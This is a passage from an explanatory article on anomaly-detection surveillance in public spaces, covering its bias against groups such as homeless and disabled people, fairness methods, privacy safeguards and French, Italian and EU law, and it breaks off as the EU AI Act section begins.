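### Homeless people and abandoned objects

In the French trial, the software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, especially homeless people, as abandoned objects. It was checking for a known event, unattended luggage, and used no model of normal behaviour. A one-class detector would make a different mistake, flagging someone asleep in the hall if few people slept there during the training weeks.

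The Comité d'évaluation does not report how often the software mistook people for abandoned objects. Of the SNCF's 168 false alerts about abandoned objects during the Olympics, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from puddles, reflections and lighting, so at most 39 came from people. The committee considered this confusion more serious than the others and warned that it could lead to the targeting of homeless people if somebody used the software beyond its legal purposes.

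The Défenseure des droits, France's official defender of rights, also said that software might classify equipment that disabled people need as a forbidden object, or that an operator might deliberately use it to find groups standing still in working-class districts. She thought the short list of permitted events reduced these risks, but a one-class detector has no such list. The operators denied any bias, and the committee found no discriminatory use in the trial, though it called the risk real.

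In July 2026, *Sous-amendement n°1091* (Vicot, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) cited the cases involving homeless people as a reason to end algorithmic video surveillance in 2027 instead of 2030. The National Assembly rejected the proposal.

### Measuring and narrowing the gap

Most research on fairness in anomaly detection uses photographs, tables of personal data or handwritten digits. Zhang and Davidson (2020), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, modified Deep SVDD, the one-class network that places normal data close to a fixed centre. They measured fairness with the p%-rule, which compares how often the detector flags two groups:

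min( P(s > t | z = 1) / P(s > t | z = 0), P(s > t | z = 0) / P(s > t | z = 1) )

Here s is the anomaly score, t the threshold and z the group. Equal treatment gives 1, and a common American employment guideline sets a minimum of 0.8. The concourse example above gives about 0.1.

Their version, Deep Fair SVDD, adds a second network that tries to guess a person's group from the embedding. The first network trains to keep normal data near the centre while making the second network guess badly. It minimises

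L_SVDD − λL_D

where L_SVDD is the usual Deep SVDD objective, L_D is the second network's error and λ sets how much fairness counts. The table shows how many people each version flagged in two of the four datasets.

| Data | Groups | Deep SVDD | Deep Fair SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida criminal defendants | Others : African Americans | 198 : 336 | 263 : 271 |
| Celebrity photographs | Women : men | 854 : 1,146 | 980 : 1,020 |

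For the defendants, the training set consisted of people whom police had not rearrested within two years, and rearrest was the anomaly. For the photographs, it consisted of faces labelled attractive, and faces labelled plain were the anomalies. Deep Fair SVDD passed the 0.8 guideline on all four datasets. Its AUC was slightly lower than Deep SVDD's on three of them and slightly higher on the celebrity photographs. Men and women were equally common among the normal and the anomalous faces in those photographs, so any link between gender and the score could only have been an error.

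If a system flags two groups equally often but real anomalies are more common in one, the other group will usually have a higher false-alarm rate.

The fix may also fail when one group is much smaller. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, tested existing methods on handwritten digits from two sources, with the smaller source standing in for a minority. Unlike one-class detectors, these methods searched for outliers in data that already contained anomalies. Each flagged 1,200 digits:

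| Detector | Larger group: correct / flagged | Smaller group: correct / flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FairOD | 117 / 984 | 35 / 216 |
| FairSVDD | 292 / 424 | 198 / 776 |
| FairAD | 630 / 809 | 247 / 391 |

About 69 per cent of the digits that FairSVDD, a fair version of Deep SVDD, flagged in the larger group were anomalies, compared with 26 per cent in the smaller group. FairOD treated the groups more evenly, but about seven in eight of its flags were wrong. FairAD, designed by Wu and colleagues, gives the smaller group's reconstruction error more weight during training and pulls the two groups' embeddings together. In its designers' own test, it did better on both the share of flags that were correct and the even treatment of the groups.

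The evidence that collecting more examples of the minority makes detectors fairer is mixed. When Zhang and Davidson trained ordinary detectors on equal numbers from each group, fairness usually improved only a little, and on one digit dataset it got worse. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 with the same share of true outliers, then made one group smaller, more varied or noisier in its measurements. All four detectors they tested, including FairOD, became unfair under some of these changes. The researchers point out that real groups can differ in these ways even when the data collection is not at fault.

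Unequal treatment is not inevitable, however. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) tested an autoencoder and Deep SVDD on 63,233 face photographs with 111 descriptive tags. In over 70 per cent of the 222 combinations of tag and detector, the flagging rates for people with and without the tag differed by less than 20 per cent. The exceptions were hard to predict. On celebrity photographs, the autoencoder flagged bearded faces 3.2 times as often as other faces, while Deep SVDD flagged them 1.3 times as often. On a second collection, both ratios were below 1.1. Deep SVDD, which defines normal more narrowly, was less fair overall. Of the four possible causes studied, a group's small size had the weakest link with unfair treatment, and the difficulty of compressing its images had the strongest.

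No published study appears to compare a one-class detector's false-alarm rates for different groups on surveillance footage. The closest recent work on video concerns models that recognise known actions. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) varied the skin colour of computer-generated people while keeping their movements identical, and some popular models gave significantly different results.

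Deep Fair SVDD also requires a group label for every training example. In a station, somebody would have to classify passengers by race or disability, which would be very intrusive. Measuring the gap in alert rates is easier. The operator could ask volunteers who use wheelchairs or walking frames to pass through the hall and compare their alerts with those of other volunteers. At the rates in the concourse example, 500 passes by each group would produce about 35 alerts for the first group and about three for the second.

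### From unusual to suspicious

Treating an alert as a reason to suspect somebody depends on four claims:

1. The person's behaviour lies far from the normality model.
2. Behaviour far from the model is rare in this place.
3. Rare behaviour is more likely to be harmful than common behaviour.
4. It is likely enough to be harmful to justify suspecting this person.

The detector measures how far a clip is from its training recordings, within the limits of its features. Whether a distant clip shows rare behaviour depends on those recordings, and a knocked camera or a new bus stop can make common behaviour score as distant.

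Whether rare behaviour is more often harmful has to be tested in each place. Rashidi objects that anomaly detectors flag a change in the data, "not danger", and that products sold for detecting suspicious behaviour treat the two as the same. Still, rarity can be evidence of harm. In the previous section's worked example, an alert raised the probability of a real incident ninetyfold, from about 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent.

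Whether an alert justifies suspecting a particular person depends partly on how often the detector wrongly flags people like them. Suppose that one in 8,640 passengers is doing something harmful, in both the majority and the minority, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of those passengers. With the false-alarm rates in the table above, an alert about a majority passenger is right 1.5 per cent of the time, and one about a minority passenger 0.15 per cent. The two alerts look the same on the operator's screen, but the one about the minority passenger is only a tenth as strong as evidence, whatever the legal standard of suspicion.

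### Replies in the detector's defence

A one-class detector uses no protected category, but groups can still fare differently because other features vary with group membership. This happened with Ding and colleagues' detectors, which also received no group labels. A pose-based detector doesn't receive skin colour, so it would not react to it as the action-recognition models did, but its skeleton data would still show a person's limp.

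The detector applies one threshold to everybody, so two people with identical features get identical treatment. Separate thresholds could equalise false-alarm rates between groups, but the system would have to classify each passenger by group before choosing a threshold. Livanos and Davidson note that this assumes it is ethical and legal to use a sensitive characteristic in this way. Raising the minority's threshold would also make the detector miss more real incidents involving that group. A better option is to give wheelchair users, for example, their own component in a Gaussian mixture, which lowers their scores without changing the threshold.

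Defenders also argue that the alternative is human operators, who mostly watch the places where they expect trouble. RATP said that its software flagged all kinds of people in forbidden zones, starting with its own staff. That is good evidence for a known-event detector that only checks where somebody is standing, but nobody seems to have compared the people a one-class detector flags with those operators would have chosen to watch.

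Operators also choose which alerts to pursue, so their bias can add to the detector's. If they follow up half of the 35 daily false alarms about the minority and a fifth of the 64 about the majority, the minority's share rises from about 35 per cent of the false alarms to 58 per cent of those followed up.

At the least, an alert prompts a second look, which may take seconds. Nearly all the French alerts ended there, so each probably did little harm. But in the example, a daily passenger from the minority would get about 26 such looks a year, compared with two or three for one from the majority. A look can also lead to further action. The Comité d'évaluation observed that operators could follow a flagged person from camera to camera by eye, and that an alert about a forbidden zone could end in the arrest of a graffiti writer. At Kottbusser Tor, police officers can check people without suspecting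 them of anything.

### When stops seem to confirm the system

Suppose that police check everyone flagged in the example, and that 3 per cent of passengers in each group carry something illegal, such as a small amount of a drug. After 100 days, police have found 105 offences among 3,500 minority passengers checked and 192 among 6,400 majority passengers checked. The minority makes up 5 per cent of passengers but 35 per cent of recorded offenders, so offending appears about ten times as common in that group, although the rate is the same in both.

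The detector also appears to have uncovered 297 offences, but stopping 9,900 passengers at random would have uncovered the same number. Police don't see this because they rarely check people the software hasn't flagged.

If police lower the alarm threshold on the cameras where most offences turned up, they will stop more of the same people and find more offences. Wu and colleagues describe a similar effect in child welfare, where records of poverty and dependence on benefits can mark families as high-risk and bring more investigations. Retraining can make the problem worse. If people whom police often stop start avoiding the station, they will appear less in the next training recordings and lie even further from the model of normal behaviour.

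Counting responses as successes has the same weakness. During the Paralympics, the Paris police judged 55 of their 431 alerts operationally useful because these had led the command room to act. This figure measures how often staff acted on an alert, but they might have acted just as often on other clips. To find out, a control room could mix randomly chosen clips with the flagged ones, without telling operators which is which, and compare how often each kind leads to a justified response. Police could test stops the same way, by checking a random sample of passengers and comparing the results for each group.

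## What constant monitoring reveals, and technical ways to reveal less

A passenger who never triggers an alert still supplies data. To learn what is normal on the concourse, the software has to record and analyse everyone who crosses it for several weeks, and afterwards it scores every window in which anyone appears. If normality has to be learned at each site, as Mumcu and colleagues argue, a better algorithm would not remove the need for this data. Passengers can't easily decline, either. DCU TrustLAB's *Balancing Privacy and Trust* points out that people can opt out of a phone app but not out of a video sensor they walk, cycle or drive past on their street.

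### Footage that nobody watches

Ordinary CCTV records everyone too, but hardly anyone watches the footage. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2019) says this leaves people "practically obscure", a phrase from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision. Gathering video became cheap, but analysing it stayed expensive, and that expense protected people. In a control room with 500 cameras, an operator who watches one feed at a time sees 0.2 per cent of the footage, while a detector that runs on every feed analyses all of it.

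The algorithm determines what the normality model keeps. A single Gaussian keeps only the features' averages and how much they vary. A map of regions, like the one Yang and Radke built for a city street, records what moves through each part of the picture, in which direction and how fast. With a separate model for each hour, such a map could show when the station hall empties, when the cleaners arrive and where a group gathers to pray. If one cleaner works alone in the hall at five in the morning, the model for that hour describes one person's habits.

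Other algorithms keep some of the recorded examples. A one-class support vector machine has to keep its support vectors, which are training windows and include every window left outside its boundary. The selection method that many nearest-neighbour detectors use drops most examples of ordinary commuters, but may keep one of a man with a walking frame and another of a woman asleep on a bench. The people who stand out most are therefore the most likely to leave a lasting trace. That trace may be an embedding instead of a picture, but tests described below found that embeddings reveal a good deal about appearance.

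A station that retrains its detector every month on the latest four weeks of footage always has about four weeks of everybody's movements in storage, however quickly it deletes footage kept for other purposes.

### Acting normal for the camera

Stanley worries most about a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful behaviour because they fear the consequences of being watched. He imagines two old friends being silly in the street until one remembers that the cameras might report them as "anomalous". They stop, although probably nothing would have happened. He singles out one-class detection, which he calls the "deviation approach". He argues that once people know unusual movements attract attention, they will work out what counts as normal in each place and adjust their behaviour to fit.

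This happens only if people know about the detector and care about its alerts. It also matters that they can't tell what will set it off. Drivers know which rule a speed camera enforces, but a one-class detector has no list of forbidden acts, so station staff could not tell a busker whether singing would raise an alert without testing it.

In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney list uncertainty, surveillance, personalisation and authority as things that strengthen chilling effects. The essay mainly concerns systems that recognise people's faces and fine them on the spot for breaking rules, so only part of it applies to a detector that identifies nobody. Its long-term argument applies better. Schneier and Penney point out that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana became acceptable only after a counterculture had experimented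 with them while they were still widely thought immoral. Monitoring that discouraged such experiments would also have prevented the change. A one-class detector could discourage them even where they were legal, since one trained on footage of a street in 1960 would probably have flagged two men holding hands.

The argument draws on history and contains no measurements. Stanley concedes that people have grown used to surveillance cameras, and they might get used to automated analysis as well.

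Another objection applies even if monitoring doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that collecting information has to be appropriate to the setting it came from, and that passing it on has to follow that setting's rules. A man crying on a bench in the concourse expects strangers to see him and forget him. If the software sends a clip of him to a control room that stores it, the information has moved to a setting with different rules. On Nissenbaum's account, this violates his privacy even though he was in public. Nissenbaum concluded that public surveillance amounts to injustice and "even tyranny".

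The theory allows some alerts. Nissenbaum (2007) presents it as a framework for judging flows of information between people or organisations, and passengers presumably expect a station to notice somebody on the track. But if most stations install detectors, passengers may come to see them as normal, and critics would then need some reason beyond current expectations to object.

### What experiments have measured

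No published experiment appears to compare how people behave in a public place before and after a one-class detector starts running there. The closest evidence comes from laboratory studies and questionnaires.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, compared people who thought an algorithm was monitoring them with people who thought a person was. The study measured autonomy as how free participants felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

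| Study | Participants | Situation | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | Recalled their own experiences | Autonomy 2.81 | Autonomy 3.32 |
| 2 | 157 | Invented theme-park attractions over Zoom | 6.07 ideas | 8.37 ideas |
| 3 | 117 | Same task, with the two conditions more alike | 6.18 ideas | 7.74 ideas |
| 4 | 814 | Imagined a call-centre job with evaluated calls | Autonomy 2.49 | Autonomy 2.85 |

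In the second and third studies, the "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had created. Both groups received the same message saying they were not producing enough ideas. In the second study, 31 per cent of participants monitored by the "AI" criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of those monitored by a human. In the fourth study, the difference in autonomy disappeared when participants read that the monitoring was meant to help them improve and not to evaluate them.

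These studies had no unwatched group, so they can't show how much either kind of monitoring changes behaviour. The participants also knew that somebody or something was judging their work, whereas a passenger gets no signal from a detector until a guard arrives. The paper quotes a student who said of automated exam monitoring, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". This closely matches Stanley's prediction, but it is one person's account of an exam.

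In *Big brother*, Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024) compared watched students with an unwatched group. They showed 54 undergraduates faces in one eye and a flickering pattern in the other, which kept the faces out of awareness for a few seconds. The students who knew that people in the next room were watching them on CCTV noticed the faces after 3.02 seconds on average, compared with 3.79 for the others. In a follow-up with 42 students and striped patterns instead of faces, the two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that the watched students were not simply trying harder.

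The effect is large, but the sample is small, and the paper's abstract and methods section swap the sizes of the two groups (24 and 30). The students sat at a chin rest facing four cameras, and the watchers were human. Nearly all the watched students described the feeling as mild, and all believed it had not affected their performance, so surveys that ask people whether cameras affect them may miss some effects.

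Visible cameras can change behaviour for the better. *The Influence of the Presentation of Camera Surveillance on Cheating* describes an earlier study in which people were more willing to help others when a camera was visible. The effect appeared only among people with a strong need for approval, and only for behaviour that the camera could record.

Attitudes are easier to measure than behaviour, and *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed attitudes to traffic cameras in China, Europe and the United States. It collected 720 responses, of which at most 601 remained after exclusions. Respondents in all three regions preferred cameras with human operators to cameras with AI, and their least preferred system was one that publicly displays offenders. Chinese respondents accepted the AI versions more readily than European and American respondents did. These were known-event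 systems that recognise traffic violations. The researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, so the sample may not represent any of the three populations.

A transport operator could test the chilling effect by announcing the detector in a randomly chosen half of its stations and counting how many people linger, sing or gather in groups before and after. The counting would require cameras in every station, but comparing the two halves would show what the announcement had changed.

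### When only a computer is watching

Defenders of automated monitoring usually reply that software intrudes less than a guard. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Networking Systems for Video Anomaly Detection*, say that sending only the anomalous parts for human review reduces storage and helps to remove public concern about privacy. They add that human inspection can also leak biometric details and sensitive speech. The argument has some merit, because a guard might recognise a neighbour and tell friends, or zoom in on an attractive passenger, and software has no motive to do either.

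However, a detector can either increase or reduce the amount of footage people watch. One operator's seat, staffed around the clock, means 24 hours of human viewing a day. With 500 cameras, the detector in the earlier worked example would send about 120 hours of false alarms a day, so staff who checked every alert would watch five times as much as before. At the false-alert rate of the Paris transport operator RATP, whose software looked only for listed events, the same 500 cameras would produce about 45 ten-second clips a day, or seven and a half minutes. The reply therefore holds only if the detector has a very low false-alarm rate and operators stop watching the live feeds.

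Nor does the system discard normal footage during the training weeks, when normal footage is what it needs.

Stanley's more basic answer is that people fear bad consequences more than they fear being watched by a human. They speak freely to a doctor or priest because they trust that nothing bad will come of it. For the same reason, they will learn to fear a computer that can summon a guard. On that reasoning, though, a detector whose alerts almost always end at an operator's screen, as in the French trial, should worry people much less than one that can lead to a police check, as at Kottbusser Tor.

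### Microphones and speech

A microphone may pick up all of a quiet conversation, while a camera in the same spot reveals little of it. A one-class sound detector has to learn from weeks of ordinary sound, and in a station much of that is people talking.

Converting the sound into features does not solve the privacy problem. Many text-to-speech programs generate a mel spectrogram and turn it into a voice, so it may also be possible to turn a detector's spectrograms into intelligible speech if they are detailed enough. Some detectors, including the one Hayashi and colleagues tested with subway recordings, work on the waveform itself.

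Known-event systems raise the same problem when their targets include voices. Flock Safety, an American company best known for its number-plate cameras, also sells microphones that detect gunshots, and in 2025 it extended them to sounds of human distress. A gunshot detector can ignore everything except sudden bangs, but a distress detector has to examine voices to tell screams from shouting, laughter and children playing.

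The extension also shows how software can give installed equipment a new purpose. In the commentary *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, Bondank (2026) and Matthew Cavedon similarly complain that Flock promised to read number plates but built surveillance that can track dissenters. Recording speech can also break wiretap laws, which the next section covers.

Designers can choose features from which nobody could reconstruct speech, for example by storing only the average energy in each frequency band over a whole second. Speech contains around ten distinct sounds a second, so the average blends them and the words are lost. Averaging also makes short sounds harder to detect. A crash that lasts a tenth of a second and is as loud as the background doubles the energy while it lasts, raising the log energy by 0.69, but it raises the one-second average by only 10 per cent, or 0.10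 in log energy. Averaging also makes the background steadier, which offsets some of the loss in detectability, though less when the noise rises and falls slowly. The stored numbers would still show that people were talking, how loudly, and roughly whether their voices were high or low.

Deleting voices before analysis protects speech better, but it also deletes screams. Whichever design a station's operator chose, they would need to know how many words a speech recogniser could recover from the stored features and how many incidents the detector still caught. The experiments in homes and stations described earlier measured only detection.

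### Hiding what people look like

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Video Anomaly Detection*, sort privacy protections by when they act. Some limit what the camera captures, for example with thermal or depth sensors. Others remove details of appearance from the video before the software learns from it, or protect data that would otherwise travel between computers.

One-class detectors can work directly from body pose, which leaves out most of what the camera records. At 25 frames a second, the x and y coordinates of 17 joints for each of 40 passengers come to 34,000 numbers a second, about one two-thousandth of the camera's data. The loss of accuracy can be small. On the ShanghaiTech campus dataset, where most anomalies are unusual movements, one pose detector's frame-level AUC was only 0.03 below that of one of the best other one-class detectors. The loss is much larger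 if the anomaly is an object such as a knife or an abandoned bag.

Skeletons can still single people out by gait. Suppose the software measures step rhythm, the ratio of leg to trunk length and arm swing, and sorts each into ten equally common ranges. If the three measures are independent, there are 1,000 equally likely combinations, and about 61 per cent of 500 regular passengers would have one that no other passenger shares. The operator could then link their journeys from day to day without knowing their names. Real measurements are noisy and related to one another, which lowers that share, but a longer recording supplies more of them. Rescaling the skeletons hides a person's height but leaves all three measures intact.

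The simplest way to reveal less is to blur or black out people. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2023) report in *TeD-SPAD* that, in earlier research, blurring, blocking and lowering the resolution reduced accuracy more than they reduced the leakage of private information. Blurring people also depends on a program that finds them first, and anyone it misses stays visible. *Unmasking Performance Gaps* (2025) introduced an anonymised copy of the UCF-Crime videos so that researchers could compare blurring, masking, encryption and replacement by avatars on the same footage.

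TeD-SPAD learns what to hide. It trains three networks together. The first, the anonymiser, redraws each frame. The second tries to recognise the action in the redrawn video. The third looks at single frames and tries to match those that come from the same video, which is easy if clothes, faces or surroundings are still recognisable. The anonymiser minimises

L_T − λL_B

where L_T is the second network's error, L_B is the third network's error and λ sets how much privacy counts. The anonymiser therefore does well when the action is still recognisable and the frames are hard to match.

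Recognising an action is different from finding an anomaly, which requires telling one moment of a video from another. Fioresi and colleagues therefore added a second term to L_T:

L_D = max{ d(z_t, z̃_t) − d(z_t, z_t′) + μ, 0 }

Here z_t is the embedding of a short clip, z̃_t is the embedding of the same clip after changes such as cropping or a colour shift, z_t′ is the embedding of a clip from another moment in the same video, and d is the distance between two embeddings. The term is zero when z_t is at least μ farther from z_t′ than from z̃_t.

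They measured privacy by training a network to guess attributes such as gender, hair colour and clothing from anonymised photographs. They scored the network by mean average precision, which is 100 per cent for perfect guesses. They measured accuracy with a weakly supervised detector on UCF-Crime, so the results do not directly show how much accuracy a one-class detector would lose. The first row of the table is calculated from the reductions they report.

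| Frames | Attribute prediction | Frame-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 62% | about 0.78 |
| Anonymised, without L_D | 52.7% | 0.739 |
| With L_D, other moment chosen at random | 42.2% | 0.748 |
| With L_D, other moment close by | 46.3% | 0.761 |
| With L_D, other moment far away | 28.7% | 0.710 |

The main version, in the third row, reduced attribute prediction by 32.25 per cent and the AUC by 3.69 per cent (3.96 in the paper's introduction). The version in the last row cut attribute prediction by more than half and lowered the AUC by about 0.07. A station could choose its own balance between privacy and detection performance.

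Both scores are hard to interpret. Random guessing would score above zero on attribute prediction, because its average precision would equal the share of photographs with each attribute, so some of the remaining 42 per cent is not leakage. The AUC on UCF-Crime mostly reflects how well a detector ranks whole videos, so a small drop may hide a larger loss in detecting when something happens. The privacy test also used still photographs, which do not show gait.

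Fioresi and colleagues say that people can hardly tell what is going on in the anonymised videos. An operator who receives an alert would therefore have to dismiss or act on it with little idea of what happened, or look at the original footage, which the station would then have to keep.

A system that stores no pictures may still store information about appearance. Fioresi and colleagues used embeddings from a network trained to recognise actions to predict the same kinds of attribute. The score was 63.2 per cent with ordinary embeddings and 52.3 per cent with anonymised frames, a relative reduction of only 17 per cent. This matters for nearest-neighbour detectors because their memory consists of embeddings.

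*Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025) adds a small anonymiser to a large pretrained video network to reduce privacy leakage from its embeddings, without retraining the network. It reports 35 per cent less leakage and nearly the original performance on several tasks, including anomaly detection on UCF-Crime. The network still receives the original video, so the method protects only what comes afterwards.

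### Keeping recordings at the camera

A computer inside or beside the camera can score the video and delete it immediately. If it runs the same model as a central server would, it loses no accuracy, though small devices may need a smaller model. The amount of footage that leaves the device then depends on the alerts. At the 86 false alarms a day in the worked example, each camera would send out about 14 minutes of footage daily, or 1 per cent of what it records. The operator can also change the software later so that the device sends everything.

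Federated training also keeps the training footage local. Each camera's computer trains a shared model on its own recordings and sends only the updated weights to a server, which combines them. One-class detectors gain less from this than other kinds because each camera needs its own model of normality, but cameras can still benefit from sharing the network that produces embeddings.

The weights can still carry traces of the footage. Liu and colleagues list two further protections used in such systems. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it can't read, and differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person. A training method M is differentially private if

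P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for any set S of possible models and any two sets of recordings, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. Fioresi and colleagues mention an earlier autoencoder for video anomaly detection that used differential privacy, but its designers tested it only on image quality, so the cost in missed incidents is unknown.

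Differential privacy makes it harder for a detector to learn that rare kinds of people are normal. Suppose that training without one wheelchair user's recordings has only a 10 per cent chance of producing a detector that accepts him. With ε at 1, adding his recordings can raise that chance to at most 27 per cent. A station that used this protection could therefore keep flagging this harmless man, however often he appeared in the training weeks.

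None of these designs changes what happens after an alert. When a guard asks the man on the bench for his name, station staff learn who he is, even if the software never had an image of his face. The detector also still scores everyone, and a skeleton that shows a limp can still score higher than one without. Passengers can't see whether a camera blurs faces or deletes its footage, so they have the same reason to behave cautiously.

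## The law on automated detection of abnormal behaviour

Few laws mention anomaly detection, so a station that installs a one-class detector mostly has to work out how rules on cameras, personal data, police stops and eavesdropping apply to it. France has legislated specifically for software that analyses behaviour on surveillance video, but the terms largely exclude detectors that have no list of events to look for.

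### France's predetermined events

In July 2022 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, said that public authorities needed a specific law before they could use such software to detect offences in the street. Parliament passed one for the Paris Olympics. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023, which authorised the trial described earlier, allowed algorithms to analyse images from security cameras and drones, but only to detect "predetermined events" that might reveal a risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree that August named the eight events used in the trial.

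Article 10 also bars the software from processing biometric data, using face recognition or linking its results automatically to other databases. The software may only alert an operator to an event it was programmed to detect, and nobody may base a decision about an individual, or a prosecution, on the alert alone. The Comité d'évaluation therefore described an alert as a decision aid that never replaces a person. It concluded that the trial, as designed and run, did not infringe civil liberties, although the public had been poorly informed.

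More than sixty members of parliament challenged the law before the trial began. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld article 10 subject to one reservation (*Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023*, 2023). The law allowed a prefect, the state's local representative, to suspend a permit once the conditions for it no longer held. The court interpreted this as requiring the prefect to end the permit immediately.

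A one-class detector conflicts with this framework in several ways, most plainly with the requirement that events be "predetermined". An operator who receives an alert about an abandoned bag knows which listed event the alert is meant to indicate, and can check. An anomaly score does not identify an event. Nobody decided beforehand that a choir or a man asleep in the hall should raise an alert, and the supplier could not have listed them.

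The law's purpose is another obstacle, because everything a French system looks for must have some connection with terrorism or serious harm, and most departures from a normality model have none. A one-class detector could catch fights and fires because they are unusual, but it would also alert operators to harmless unusual events, which the law does not allow the software to report.

Learning on site raises a further problem. In a 2018 decision about data protection, the constitutional court ruled that an administration may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the people responsible for it. A detector that retrains itself every month comes close to that description, though its alerts are not decisions. The question did not arise in the trial, because the interior ministry had excluded such software. Permits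 also lasted a month at a time, so a detector that needed three weeks of recordings would have spent most of its first permit learning.

The boundary is less clear for one of the eight events, movement against the common direction of traffic. Software could learn that direction from ordinary footage and flag anyone moving the other way. This would be a one-class detector with a single feature, but it would report a listed event. The law therefore restricts the events an alert can report more clearly than the algorithm that produces it.

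### From the Olympics to 2030

The permission expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a bill on transport security, but the constitutional court struck out the extension on 24 April. An amendment must have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and the court found none between transport security and this experiment. The court ruled only on parliamentary procedure and did not decide whether a longer experiment would be constitutional. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group, cited the ruling in a submission on a later law.

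The bill for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps was another way to extend the experiment. According to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, Article 35 extended it only until 2027, more than two years before the Games.

Parliament moved the date again before it arrived. On 21 July 2026 it passed the RIPOST law, a public-order law that also deals with illegal raves and dangerous street riding. The text that the Assemblée nationale (2026) put to its final vote lets the experiment run until 31 December 2030 and widens it. Under the 2023 law, the software could run only at sporting, recreational and cultural events and around them, including on nearby public transport. It can now run at other events that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm, and in buildings and public places that the interior minister puts on a list. The length of a permit depends on the place:

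| Where the cameras are | Longest permit |
|---|---|
| Events particularly exposed to risk, their surroundings and public transport | One month, renewable |
| Listed places at permanent risk | As long as the permit for the cameras themselves |
| Listed places at risk because of exceptional circumstances | Expected length of the circumstances, up to three months, renewable |
| Drones and other aircraft | As long as the permit for the aircraft's cameras |

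The government explained the change in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), which restored the article after it had dropped out of the bill. It gave an international summit as an example of the new events and a tourist site as an example of the new places. It also said that more varied and frequent use would provide more evidence for the final evaluation, as Dumont and de La Gontrie had recommended in their Senate report. Wider use is a reasonable response to the thin evidence from the first trial, provided that missed incidents are counted this time.

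In decision 2026-915 DC of 14 August, the constitutional court upheld most of the law (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026). The parts it struck out included a provision on police officers' pseudonyms, whose scope it found too imprecise (Boursorama, *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?*, 2026). The video article remains in the enacted law as article 50 (La Quadrature du Net, *Loi RIPOST adoptée*, 2026).

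La Quadrature du Net warns that permits of three months, renewable for as long as a threat lasts, could make the analysis almost permanent. The text allows longer permits for places at permanent risk. French camera permits last up to five years, so a listed station could run the software on a single permit until the experiment ends. The group also points out that prefects have interpreted the risk broadly, authorising the software for Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. The minister had not yet published the list of places when the group wrote in September.

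Following the court's 2023 reservation, the new law also requires a permit to be suspended as soon as the conditions for it cease to hold. The law still covers only predetermined events. The government sets the list of events by decree and could lengthen it without returning to parliament, but an entry such as "unusual behaviour" would leave the word "predetermined" with little meaning. The longer permits allow enough time for the weeks of training a one-class detector needs, but the restriction to predetermined events remains a legal obstacle.

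Shops are still outside the scheme. La Quadrature du Net reports that the joint committee of the two chambers dropped an amendment that would have legalised software for spotting thieves in supermarkets. The Assemblée nationale had already passed at first reading a separate bill allowing an anti-theft experiment in shops until the end of 2027, but that bill has stalled.

### Microphones in Orléans and Trento

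The French experiment covers images only. In 2021, the city of Orléans agreed with the company Sensivic to test microphones attached to street cameras. The microphones would detect abnormal sounds such as screams or breaking glass and alert the operators, who could then check the video. La Quadrature du Net took the city to court.

Orléans argued that the sensors only detected vibrations in the air and processed no personal data. On 12 July 2024, the administrative court rejected this argument. The microphones were coupled to cameras, so an operator who received an alert could identify the people who had made the sound. The system therefore processed personal data and needed a legal basis. The court accepted that the system might be useful to the city's police but not that it was necessary, and annulled the decision to run the test.

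The reasoning doesn't depend on how the software decides that a sound is abnormal, so it applies equally to a one-class detector and to one trained on screams. It also applies to systems that keep no recordings. A city could delete every sound within a second and still process personal data, because the alert is meant to make somebody look at whoever made the noise. The argument might not apply to a microphone with no camera nearby, but that microphone would also be much less useful to a control room.

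Trento, in northern Italy, took part in two EU-funded research projects. One, MARVEL, combined footage from the city's cameras with sound from street microphones to develop software that could detect risks to public safety. Its research included detectors for audio-visual anomalies. The other, PROTECTOR, combined video with hostile messages from social media to assess threats to places of worship. The city said it had anonymised the data before analysis.

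In January 2024, the Italian data protection authority fined the city of Trento €50,000 and ordered it to delete the data. The authority found that the city had no legal basis for the processing, since scientific research is not among a municipality's tasks, and that its notices to the public were incomplete. The city had also failed to assess the risks properly before it started, and its anonymisation was inadequate. Altering a speaker's voice, for example, does not anonymise a conversation if the words still identify the speaker or the person being discussed.

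Both cases were about collection, which matters more for one-class detection than for other kinds. A supplier can train a gunshot detector on recordings made elsewhere, but a city without a legal basis for recording its own streets cannot train a one-class detector, even if the finished system would protect privacy. Using features from which nobody can recover speech, as the previous section described, would answer the Italian objection about anonymisation but not the objection that a city may lack the authority to collect the sound.

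### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans some uses, imposes detailed duties on those it classes as high-risk, and places few or no obligations on most others.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Four are relevant to public surveillance:

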